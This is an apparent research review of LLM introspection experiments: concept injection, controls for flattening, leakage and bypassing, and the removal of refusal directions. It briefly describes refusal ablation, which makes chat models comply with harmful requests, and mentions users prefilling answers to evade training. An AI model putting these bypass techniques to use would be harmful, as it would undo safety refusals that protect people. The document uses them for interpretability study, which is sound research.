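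In an independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, no answer in 400 injected trials met all of Lindsey's conditions, and there were no false positives in 80 controls. At low injection strengths the text was coherent but the concept did not appear, while at high strengths it appeared in gibberish. The ability to report injected concepts may come from Anthropic's post-training.

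A larger study of the same model suggests a simpler explanation for the null result, which is that the concepts were injected too late in the model. The result comes mainly from injections at layer 84 of 126, chosen to match the depth that worked in Opus, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found that Llama's detection rate fell from 31.7% at layer 30 to 4.3% at layer 70, and that it named the concept correctly only 0.7% of the time at layer 80. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes even if every answer were coherent. The attempt also used just two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and a compressed version of the model with less precise numbers. It shows that Opus's best depth does not carry over to Llama, but it is weak evidence about whether Llama can detect injections at all.

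The null result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* is harder to dismiss. It rests on more than 78,000 measurements across eight models with up to about 15 billion parameters. The interventions were broader than concept vectors and included zeroing, rescaling and adding noise to activations. The AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a random altered trial gets a higher detection score than a random unaltered one. Yet a probe detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another.

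In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes/no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. The confidence ratings could partly reflect a report that the yes/no answer suppresses. The difference could also be a direct effect of the damage, since a disturbed network may produce lower confidence ratings about anything. The fixed data format in which the models had to reply may also have contributed to the null result, since a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B.

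### From a planted state to an informative silence

The argument that a "no" on an injected trial reveals something about access or withholding has four premises:

1. The researcher added a known vector and left the text unchanged.
2. The vector carries the concept on its label, and later layers respond to it.
3. The resulting state is enough like one that the model would have in ordinary use.
4. With this vector, at this layer and strength, the model is able to report the state under some conditions.

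If all four hold, the "no" is a miss and not a correct denial.

Researchers know the vector was added because their own code added it. They can be less sure that it means what its label says, and Lindsey warns that a vector may carry other meanings for the model. As a basic check before its experiments, *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with each vector during ordinary writing and confirmed, for example, that the "cat" vector made the model bring up cats.

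The wording of a denial sometimes shows that later layers responded to the injected vector. With "irony" injected, Gemma3-27B denied noticing anything and then compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke", so the vector evidently influenced the answer. With "silk" injected, the denial contained no trace of silk, and a researcher would need a probe or the logit lens to rule out that the vector had faded before it could affect the answer.

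A report can be withheld only if the model is able to report the particular concept injected, and an average detection rate of 38% across concepts does not establish that. A "no" after "garlic" would be surprising from a model that otherwise detects garlic every time, but a "no" after "silk" is expected if the model always answers "no" to silk. The case for withholding becomes much stronger if another condition, such as a different prompt, makes the model report silk without raising its false positives.

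Even when every premise holds, the only explanation we can rule out for a model's silence is that the state was absent. The logit lens can narrow the remaining explanations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* applied it to trials where Qwen and Llama had coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in the controls, and it fell again in the late layers. On unrelated questions whose answer was no, injection tended to lower the ratio. So in the trials where the models denied an injection, the injection pushed the emerging answer towards yes, and something later pushed it back. This fits a high threshold for reporting better than a state that never reaches the self-report, though the lens can mislead at earlier layers.

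### Is a planted vector like a natural state?

The weakest premise is that the planted state resembles one the model would normally have. Models do not undergo concept injection during training, which Lindsey lists among the experiment's main limitations.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) formalize the objection in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model can read only a finite number of prompts of limited length, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations in a continuous space of possible ones. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the network, adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. The proof covers vectors made from differences between average activations, the kind used in concept injection. In tests on three models, they also found no prompt that reproduced the steered activations.

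The important questions are how far the injection moves the activations from natural ones and whether the rest of the network still handles them in the usual way. Showing that the injection leaves the set of reachable points doesn't answer either question. By the same reasoning, a vector a billionth as long would also leave that set, although no later layer would treat the result differently.

A model's natural activations tend to lie near curved surfaces called manifolds. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line, as concept injection does, moves activations far from such a surface, while steering along the surface produces more natural outputs. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage from steering as growing with distance from the surface. This would help explain why concept injection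 is useful only in a narrow range of strengths, where it is strong enough for the model to notice but not so strong that the model can't answer coherently.

Injected states are artificial, so the test can mislead in both directions. A model might detect injections only because they are abnormal, and have no self-access to its ordinary states. Or it might have self-access to ordinary states through a mechanism that does not recognise artificial ones, in which case its failure to report an injected "bread" is not evidence about whether it could report a natural thought of bread.

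Abnormality alone does not explain detection. Lindsey had to make random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8 to get any detections, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100. Zou and colleagues found that models did worse than chance at naming the position when the injected vectors were random but the same length as their concept vectors. The direction evidently matters, but it need not be meaningful. In Lindsey's experiment, subtracting a concept vector, which has no obvious meaning, worked about as well as adding one.

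Two of Lindsey's other experiments suggest that concept vectors resemble directions the model uses on its own. In one, Lindsey told the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying out a sentence. The model's activations moved towards the aquariums vector, even though nothing had been injected.

In the other experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The planted state thus stood in for an earlier intention. Checking for such an intention may be useful in everyday conversations, since users sometimes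 write part of a model's answer to get around its training. This experiment is the best evidence that a planted vector can play the role of a natural state. It does not settle whether one does so for the detection question, because the effect was strongest just over halfway through the network and did not appear with injections at the best layer for detection.

Instructing a model to think about aquariums produces a more natural state than injection does, but the model can then report the word by reading it in the prompt. Injection keeps the answer out of the text but creates an unusual state. This is less of a problem when researchers compare two conditions that use the same injection. If a model denies an injected concept such as "bread" under one prompt and reports it under another, with the same vector, layer and strength and no more false positives, the oddness of the vector cannot explain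 the difference.

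## Correct reports that do not come from self-access

A model may deny an injection of "bread" under one prompt and report the same injection under another. This shows that the model was withholding the report under the first prompt only if it could not have given the correct report without using information about its own state. If there are other ways to arrive at "Yes, bread", the second prompt may just have made one of them easier. Since Lindsey's experiment, researchers have found several, and in one small model a single shortcut explains all of the apparent detection.

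### Injection can make a model less sure of "No"

A strong steering vector disturbs computation unrelated to the question, so it may make a model less sure of any answer. Chat models start out confident that they detect no injected thought, so becoming less sure moves them towards answering "Yes".

We can measure this with *L*, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)), which is 50% when *L* is zero and about 2% when *L* is −4.

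Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, injected Lindsey's "all caps" vector into a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model always said no without the vector and sometimes said yes with it. Godet then asked, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" *L* rose similarly for both questions as the vector got stronger, and it also followed the same pattern from layer to layer. At one intermediate strength, the model said yes to the question about injection and no to the arithmetic. A researcher who tried only that strength would have found what looked like selective detection.

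*Detecting the Disturbance* found even closer agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers injected a vector while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. With the strongest injection at the first layer, accuracy was 97.3% after correcting for the model's preference for "No", compared with 50% for guessing. But *L* rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. *L* started at −3.96, so an increase of 3.19 would raise the probability of "Yes" from about 2% to 32%, and none of that increase would be specific to the question about injection.

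Lindsey had also asked unrelated questions during injection, and the model did not say yes to them more often. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that this control counts answers, and that the same change in *L* can affect answers very differently depending on where *L* starts. If *L* starts at −4, adding 4 raises the probability of "Yes" from 2% to 50%. If it starts at −10, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", adding 4 raises the probability only to 0.25%.

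Sridharan therefore compared changes in *L* itself, in 14 open models with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. Each model's score was the change on the detection question minus the change on factual questions. The average score was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163, but scores ranged from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. The interval is too narrow to support a claim about open models in general. If we treat the 14 models as the sample, the four most extreme scores Sridharan lists are enough to widen it to at least one logit on either side. The result is therefore weak evidence about any particular model. However, the negative scores show that an injection can affect an unrelated question more than the question about injection.

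Sridharan also reversed the questions to test whether injection pushes answers towards "Yes" or towards uncertainty. The predictions below assume that the model confidently answers yes to the last two questions without injection.

| Question | General push towards yes | Flattening towards uncertainty | Detection of the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | Towards yes | Towards yes | Towards yes |
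| Is the Earth flat? | Towards yes | Towards yes | No change |
| Was this a control trial? | Towards yes | Towards no | Towards no |
| Is the Earth round? | Towards yes | Towards no | No change |

The results do not fit any column well. In Qwen-235B, both reversed questions moved towards "No", so the apparent detection on the control-trial question could be flattening. In Mistral-123B, the control-trial question moved towards "No" while the factual questions moved towards "Yes". In Qwen-14B, injection made the model more likely to say that it was in a control trial. Sridharan found a clearer pattern by sorting the questions by their starting value of *L* instead of by model. Large values, positive or negative, tended to shrink towards zero.

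### What flattening leaves unexplained

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested a simpler version of this objection, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. If *w* is that direction, injecting a concept vector *v* changes the answer in proportion to *w*·*v*. Reversing *v* would then reverse the effect, so *v* and −*v* could not both push the model towards yes.

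The researchers took 1,000 random pairs of concepts that Gemma3-27B detected reasonably often, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, and in 3.2% of pairs of concepts that the model seldom detected. A single direction that pushes the model toward answering "yes" cannot produce either result, because opposite injections would have opposite effects along it.

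Another experiment shows that one direction does contribute to detection. The researchers split each concept vector into its component along the average difference between detected and missed concepts, and the remainder. For concepts that Gemma tended to detect, replacing the component along that direction with one from a missed concept reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the remainder instead reduced it to 44.4%, so both parts matter for detection.

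These results do not rule out flattening, because a disturbance that makes the model less certain could do so in either direction. The highest detection rates are better evidence against it. If injection only shrinks *L* towards zero, the probability of "Yes" can approach 50% but not exceed it. But Gemma3-27B detected "garlic" every time, so something must have pushed *L* past zero. The logit-lens results in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* are also hard to explain by flattening, because the shift towards "yes" in the middle layers did not extend to unrelated questions.

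A commenter on Godet's post found both patterns in two Gemma 2 models, depending on the concept. With a vector for "logic", *L* rose on the question about injection while the control stayed below its baseline. With a vector for "confusion", *L* and the control moved together. Most plausibly, flattening inflates detection rates in many models and explains all of the apparent detection in some, but not in Gemma3-27B.

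### Asking where instead of whether

Asking the model where a vector was injected avoids this problem. In *Introspection via localization* (Godet, 2025), the researcher injects a vector while the model reads one of five sentences. The researcher then begins the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and records which number the model predicts next. Each set of sentences gets five trials, with the same vector injected at a different sentence each time, so a preference for one number cannot raise average accuracy above 20%. If the vector flattened the model's output probabilities, it would only make the five numbers closer to equally likely.

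Godet found above-chance accuracy in models with about one billion parameters or more. Gemma3-27B reached 98% with injections at layer 18 of 62, though only on 50 predictions. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy. It also identified the more strongly injected of two sentences with up to 83% accuracy, in a design that swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. The same model's yes/no answers showed only a general shift. Accuracy on both tasks was above chance only when the injection was in early layers, and fell to chance when it was in later ones.

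Godet suggests that models may have access to the injected state and be unwilling to say so. If so, localisation is a way to elicit withheld reports. But asking where the injection occurred and asking whether it occurred also differ in difficulty. Choosing among five sentences only requires comparing them, while a yes/no answer requires a standard for what an undisturbed sentence looks like. A model that can make the comparison but lacks the standard could succeed at "where" and fail at "whether" without any disposition to deny anything, although the same result is compatible with withholding.

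It is also unclear what the model compares. A commenter on Godet's post repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 14B with different questions. The model chose the injected sentence 89% of the time when asked where the thought was, 90% when asked which sentence was most abstract, and 1% when asked which was most concrete. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the sentence seem more abstract. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, it chose the injected one at chance rate, so the vector does not make the model choose that sentence regardless of the question.

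The model evidently used information that was in its activations and not in the text, which is enough for self-access as defined here. But that information may have been only about how a sentence reads. To test whether a model withholds knowledge of *an injected thought*, a researcher would need to show that the model had more than that.

### The vector can supply its own name

Naming the concept is weaker evidence than saying yes, because injecting the vector can directly make the model more likely to output the concept's word. The output layer computes each token's logit as the dot product of the residual stream and a fixed vector *u* for that token. If an injected *αv* is still present at the last layer, it adds roughly *α*(*u*·*v*) to the logit, which is large when *v* is closely aligned with *u*. Sridharan calls this effect concept leakage.

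*Did I See It or Think It?* includes a baseline that can measure leakage. The researchers keep the vector active but leave out the explanation about injected thoughts, and ask the model for the first word that comes to mind. If the model gives the injected word about as often as it does when asked to name an injected thought, leakage is enough to explain the naming.

Leakage could even affect the yes/no answer, if a model inclined to talk about bread says yes because that lets it do so. To test this, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used one prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and another that rewarded detection but penalised mentioning any concept. Both Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives on the first prompt. Detection therefore does not require a tendency to bring up the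 concept.

The obvious way to prevent leakage in the name is to stop the injection before the answer begins. Replying to Sridharan's post, a researcher from the *Latent Introspection* team noted that Sridharan had left the vector on throughout the answer, whereas the team's experiments steer only an earlier part of the conversation. The vector can then affect the answer only through the activations the model stored while reading that part. The researcher argued that correct naming under these conditions is hard to explain by leakage or a general bias towards yes. This answers the simple version of the objection well, in which the vector acts directly on the word being written. The stored activations may still make "bread" more likely in later text, as a conversation about baking would, so the word-association baseline remains useful.

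### Registering a disturbance without its content

A model may register that something is unusual and then guess what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, found evidence for this in models' wrong guesses. When Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injected concept but named the wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733). "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess in Llama 3.1 405B, at 21%. If the model had partial information about the concept, we would expect some near misses, such as "cake" for "bread", but Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation between the wrong guesses and the injected concepts. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

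The detection prompt does not by itself prime the model to say "apple". Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "name a word", but with the detection prompt and no injection, the logit lens never put it above 0.014% at any layer. Apparently the model first claims that there is a thought and then has to produce a word.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's prewritten "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." At every layer, this raised the rate of correctly naming the injected concept more than the rate of detecting an injection. In Qwen, naming rose by as much as 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4. There were no false positives when the odd word was present without an injection, which is good evidence that the models did not infer an injection from strange text in their own turn alone.

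Sridharan tested content more directly by naming a concept in the question. For example, the question might ask whether the model detected a thought about oceans, when the injected vector was for either oceans or an unrelated concept such as masquerades. The shift towards "Yes" was not significantly larger in any of the 14 models when the concepts matched. Sridharan takes this as evidence that the models have no internal representation of the thought they report. The result is evidence that they cannot check an injection against a named concept, but a model that could detect a disturbance but not its content would give the same result.

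Some of a model's yes answers during injection may reflect the strange subject matter of the question rather than a disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen, during injection, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. At one of the settings where detection worked best, it said yes 29% of the time. It also said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Injection rarely led to a yes on plain factual questions, so ordinary controls would have missed this bias toward yes on strange ones. Detection rates at the same layers were higher than either figure, and the difference between the detection rate and the rate on these strange questions is better evidence of detection than the raw detection rate.

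If a model has detected only that something is unusual, it is not withholding a report of bread when it fails to say "bread". If an intervention makes the model say "Yes, an apple", the intervention has at most brought out a withheld report that something is unusual.

### Unusual activations or an unusual prompt

Singh and colleagues raise a further doubt about the model's "yes" answers. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "this trial is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a high score doesn't show which of the two the model responds to. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they leave the activations alone and make the prompt strange. Before explaining the experiment, they tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept, that everything is about that concept, and that it must bring the concept up in every reply.

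When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected injections with very few false positives on ordinary control trials. They also often classified the gaslight trials, in which the prompt pushes a concept on the model, as injections. This alone is only weak evidence against self-access, because neither option describes such a prompt and "an injected thought" is arguably closer. Singh and colleagues therefore added prompt manipulation as a third option. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma3-27B also passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one.

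Singh and colleagues require second-order computation as well as privileged access for introspection in a strong sense. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal. As a contrast, they describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a state's length exceeds some threshold. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring the state as such.

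Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access by design, since the text is the same with and without the vector. It is unclear whether it meets the other condition, that the model represents the information as being about itself, and Singh and colleagues say that even success on their three-way test would not settle this. Testing for withholding does not require that condition, because a disposition can keep information out of an answer either way. The gaslight result is a problem for tests that change the prompt. A prompt that urges a model to look inward and speak freely is unusual, and may produce reports of unusual states for that reason.

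Privileged access is much harder to establish for states that arise without an injection. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels computed from their own activations on sentences about right and wrong. Simple classifiers that saw only the input word vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched or outperformed the models. The researchers also scrambled the labels used to define the direction that the model had to predict, so that the direction no longer matched anything in the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy then fell almost to the level achieved by always choosing the more common label.

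The same problem appeared in a study of conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to classify their internal conflict into one of three groups. On one of the two measures, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma3-27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only word vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%. If a change of instructions made a model better at a task like this, the model might only have become better at reading the prompt.

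### Reports that bypass the state

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general form of the problem, which they call causal bypassing. An experimenter wants an intervention to change a state and that state to change the report. But the intervention may also change the report by another path, so that the report is correct without depending on the state.

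Fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it that it takes risks. If the preference then disappeared, the model would still call itself risk-seeking. Similarly, a hint in a prompt may influence the model's reasoning and separately cause the model to mention the hint. Concept leakage can also produce correct reports without self-access.

Using random values makes some of these shortcuts less plausible. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and other researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using randomly chosen weights for features of flats, refrigerators and so on. The training data never stated the weights, but the model's later reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the weights that governed its choices. The model could not have worked out the weights from common sense, and models without the training could not guess them. Training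 could still have stored a description of each weight alongside the tendency to use it. The reports would then be a kind of self-knowledge, but they would not change if the tendency did.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that Lindsey's yes/no question was the only existing test that avoided bypassing, because an "all caps" vector is unrelated to the concept of injection. They later added a note saying that the question might not avoid it after all. Flattening is one way it could fail, because an injection can produce "Yes" by disrupting the answer, regardless of which concept is injected.

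Researchers can check whether a report bypasses the state it describes by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too. If they make a model risk-seeking, then suppress the risk preference in its activations and still get "I am risk-seeking", the report did not depend on the preference. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses low-level signals in the model's activations as the states to be reported, because researchers can then verify the causal structure of the mechanism the model learns. The paper also found that the components responsible for detecting anomalies help report signals that arise within the model. This makes it somewhat more likely that the detection of injected vectors is relevant to natural states.

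### How much the rival explanations account for

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models to test how much of the results these alternatives could explain. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that the complicating factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. The models most likely to have the ability are proprietary, and outsiders cannot inject concepts into them, so Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models differ from the open ones.

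Shiller also examined how accurate answers relate to denials of mental states that come from a model's identity as an AI. Such denials make detection scores difficult to compare. A model that disclaims all thoughts on every trial has no hits and no false positives, whether or not it registered the injections. A model with the same information but no such habit will look more introspective, and so may a model that has no information but is easily pushed into claiming thoughts. The raw number of correct reports cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can an increase in that number after an intervention that removes denials.

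### Controls for a suppression test

A test of suppression compares a model before and after an intervention meant to lift the suppression, so it needs controls in both conditions. Let *D* be the change in *L* that an injection causes on the detection question, minus the change it causes on comparable unrelated questions. An intervention that only makes the model more likely to say yes raises *L* with and without the injection, so *D* stays roughly the same. If *D* was clearly positive before the intervention, information about the injection was already affecting the answer, and the additional yes answers may be reports that a high threshold had blocked. If *D* is near zero both before and after, the additional yes answers are not evidence about the state, even when they are correct.

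The following controls each address a different way of being right without access:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result that favours self-access |
|---|---|---|
| The same question without an injection | The model now says yes to everything | Fewer yes answers without the injection |
| A random vector that disrupts the model equally | Any disturbance produces a yes | Fewer yes answers with the random vector |
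| Unrelated yes/no questions during injection | Flattening or a general push towards yes | A larger change in *L* on the detection question |
| A question about a concept other than the injected one | The answer does not depend on the content | More yes answers when the concepts match |
| The same transcript without the vector | The text gives the answer away | The correct report disappears |

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. Runs without an injection are indispensable because the first figure alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model detects injections.

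A random vector usually disturbs a model less than a concept vector of the same length, so researchers should adjust the strength until both vectors change the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. With matched controls, nearly the whole effect can disappear, as it did for the pain reports that Ferrara tried to elicit.

The unrelated questions should match the question about injected thoughts in framing and in starting value of *L*. "Is the Earth flat?" is a poor match because the model is more certain of the answer and the subject is less strange. The question about the feeling of having hands is a closer match.

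A mismatched concept tests only whether the report depends on content. A model that fails this test may still be able to detect that something is unusual, so claims about what it withheld should be modest.

The text-only control matters most when the model writes several sentences before it reports anything. For example, Lindsey's model might still report a thought about amphitheaters if it were given the words "my typical amphitheaters" without the vector. If it does so as often as it does with the vector, then the vector only put the odd word into the text, and the report that followed is not evidence of self-access.

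## Removing the refusal direction

Chat models learn to decline certain requests, and the same training may teach them to deny having internal states. If it does, a researcher can remove the disposition to refuse and ask the question again. The argument that the model was withholding a report then has three premises:

1. Refusal training makes the model deny states that it could otherwise report.
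2. Removing refusal takes away that disposition without giving the model new information about the state or a new way to use it.
3. After the removal, the model correctly reports planted states more often, and its false reports do not rise to match.

Experiments have shown the increase in correct reports fairly clearly. It is much less certain that the removal adds nothing of its own.

### How the removal works

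To find the *refusal direction*, researchers give the model harmful and harmless instructions, record the residual stream at a fixed token position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This is much like Lindsey's recipe for the "bread" vector, with a kind of request in place of a word. If *r* is the resulting vector, *refusal ablation* replaces the residual stream *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *w* (*h*·*r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*

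The term after the minus sign is the part of *h* that lies along *r*, multiplied by a weight *w*. With *w* = 1, the subtraction removes all of that part and leaves everything perpendicular to *r* unchanged. In two dimensions, if *r* is (2, 0) and *h* is (3, 4), then *h*·*r* is 6 and ‖*r*‖² is 4, so the part along *r* is 1.5 times (2, 0), or (3, 0), and *h*′ is (0, 4). Researchers repeat this at every layer because later layers could otherwise add the direction back into the residual stream.

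Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that removing one direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They did not study self-reports, and they derived the direction from requests such as how to break into a computer, without using any questions about thoughts or feelings. A rise in self-reports is therefore not built into the method, but connecting refusal to help with a crime to denial of an injected thought requires a further hypothesis.

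Later work complicates that hypothesis. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of the directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, but removing them had different effects. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in four other categories.

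One of those categories is "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as if it were a person. Denying an inner life seems closer to refusing these requests than to refusing to help with a crime. Standard ablation may therefore leave much of the model's tendency to deny internal states intact, so a model that still denies a state after ablation could be withholding it. Joad and colleagues suppressed refusal more broadly with a direction made from a mixture of all 11 categories. That mixture, or the humanizing direction alone, would be better for testing denials of internal states.

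### Detection before and after

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ablated refusal in Gemma3-27B and repeated the concept-injection test. The researchers divided the model's 62 layers into 14 groups and searched for a weight for each group over 500 attempts. An AI judge scored the answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and coherence. The detection of injected thoughts played no part in the search, so the search could not directly inflate it. With injections at layer 37 and strength 2, the results were:

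| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detection with correct naming | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positives | 0% | 7.3% |

The naming results make it unlikely that the model began saying yes at random. Before the ablation, it named the right concept in 43% of the trials where it claimed detection. It also did so in about 37% of the additional detections after the ablation. A model that said yes and then guessed would rarely name the right one of 500 concepts. But the injected vector may have supplied the word directly, as it may in any naming result.

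The researchers used strength 2 because the ablated model became incoherent at higher strengths. Comparing the two models at the same strength is right for a test of withholding, since the injected state is the same in both. But it exaggerates how much ablation improves the model's best performance. At strength 4, the unmodified model detected 38% of injections with no false positives, so the gap between that and the ablated model's 63.8% is about half the gap at strength 2.

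The researchers also tested Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and repeated the Gemma test with a simpler ablation. For each model, they used the smallest of six ablation weights that made it comply with at least three of ten harmful requests. They measured success as the detection rate minus the false positive rate, both estimated from the logits for "Yes" and "No". At the best combination of layer and strength, ablation raised this difference by 14.6 percentage points in OLMo, 58.2 in Gemma, and amounts in between in the other three models. Removing a random direction of matched size left the difference at or below its original level in most settings, so the increase depends on which direction is removed.

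The sizes of these gains are uncertain because each setting had 500 injected trials but only ten controls. A model that gives no false positives in ten trials could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 26%. Picking the best of many settings also favours those that had few false positives by chance. Averaged over layers at strength 2, the gain was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo.

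### A lower threshold or better detection?

After ablation, Gemma's 63.8% hits and 7.3% false positives give a sensitivity d′ of 1.81. The sensitivity before ablation depends on the true false positive rate, which an observed rate of 0% does not determine:

| True false positive rate before ablation | d′ before | d′ after | What ablation would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.81 | Lowered the threshold and improved detection |
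| 0.1% | 1.85 | 1.81 | Lowered the threshold only |
| 0.01% | 2.48 | 1.81 | Lowered the threshold and worsened detection |

The two sensitivities are equal if the original model gives a false positive about once in 860 control trials. The data therefore fit a change in threshold alone, which we would expect if the ablation let the model make reports it already had the evidence for, but they fit an improvement in detection equally well.

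Whether ablation appears to improve sensitivity depends on the number of control trials. If the false-positive rate before ablation was 0%, the usual correction for a rate of zero gives a d′ of 1.34 with 100 controls, which makes ablation look like an improvement, and 2.05 with 1,000, which makes it look like a slight loss. Concluding with 95% confidence that sensitivity did not rise would require about 2,500 controls with no false positives. The published false-positive rate of 7.3% implies at least 41 controls for the ablated model, but there could have been several thousand.

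More samples would help only if they also covered more prompts. Control trials have no injected concept, so their prompts differ only in the trial number, which ran from 1 to 10. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that some numbers outside this range consistently cause false reports. "Trial 30", for example, reliably makes Gemma claim to detect a thought about apples. The model's false positive rate therefore depends on the version of the question.

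A related experiment gives a rough idea of the false-positive rate. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma3-27B saw an image and read about injected thoughts, and it gave three false positives in 972 trials without an injection. If the same rate held in the text-only test, d′ before ablation would be about 1.5. Because that rate rests on only three cases, d′ could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.0, a range that includes 1.81. The difference in prompts adds further uncertainty.

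These calculations also assume equal variance, which concept injection probably violates. If the standard deviation were 1.5 times as large on injected trials, a change of threshold alone would require an initial false positive rate of about one in 16,000, instead of one in 860. No realistic number of yes/no trials could test for a rate that low. Researchers would do better to record *L*, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", on every trial and compare how well it separates injected trials from controls before and after ablation. A few hundred trials could then be informative even if the model never said yes.

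### Rewarding models for affirming internal states

Ablation removes refusal in general, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also targeted denial specifically by training the same five chat models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each set had about 1,000 pairs, and within each model only the set changed between training runs. In one set, the preferred answers affirmed emotions or subjective experience and the rejected ones denied them. In another, the preferred answers claimed only a functional counterpart, along the lines of "something in me plays the same role". None of the training involved injected vectors, so the models had no examples to learn detection from.

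At strength 2, rewarding the claim of a functional counterpart widened the gap between detection and false positives in all five models. Rewarding direct claims of internal states widened it in all but Ministral-8B. The gains were largest in Gemma and Qwen and smallest in OLMo. False positives stayed near zero under both rewards.

Three control sets tested what caused the improvement. Rewarding emotional language increased detection claims but caused many more false positives. Rewarding tentative language had no effect. The third set used ordinary preference pairs to check whether any further preference training would produce the same improvement. The improvement therefore seems to depend on training models to affirm internal states, not just to sound introspective. This is the best evidence that training models to deny internal states suppresses correct reports, because the new training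 changed what the models would say about themselves without teaching them to detect the injections.

The result still does not show that only the threshold moved. The false positive rate could have risen several-fold and still be "near zero". If a model started at 10.8% hits and 0.1% false positives, lowering its threshold until it reached 30% hits would raise false positives only to about 0.9%. A small set of controls would probably miss that increase, so either a lower threshold or better detection could explain the result. The researchers also chose the injection layer and one training setting separately for each model, which may have enlarged the gains.

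Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not reproduce the effect, and it often made the models report injected thoughts whether or not there were any. A trained bias vector raised Gemma's detection of injected thoughts more than ablating the refusal direction did. But its training examples included injections, so it is harder to rule out that the training taught Gemma a new skill.

### The default "no" survives the removal

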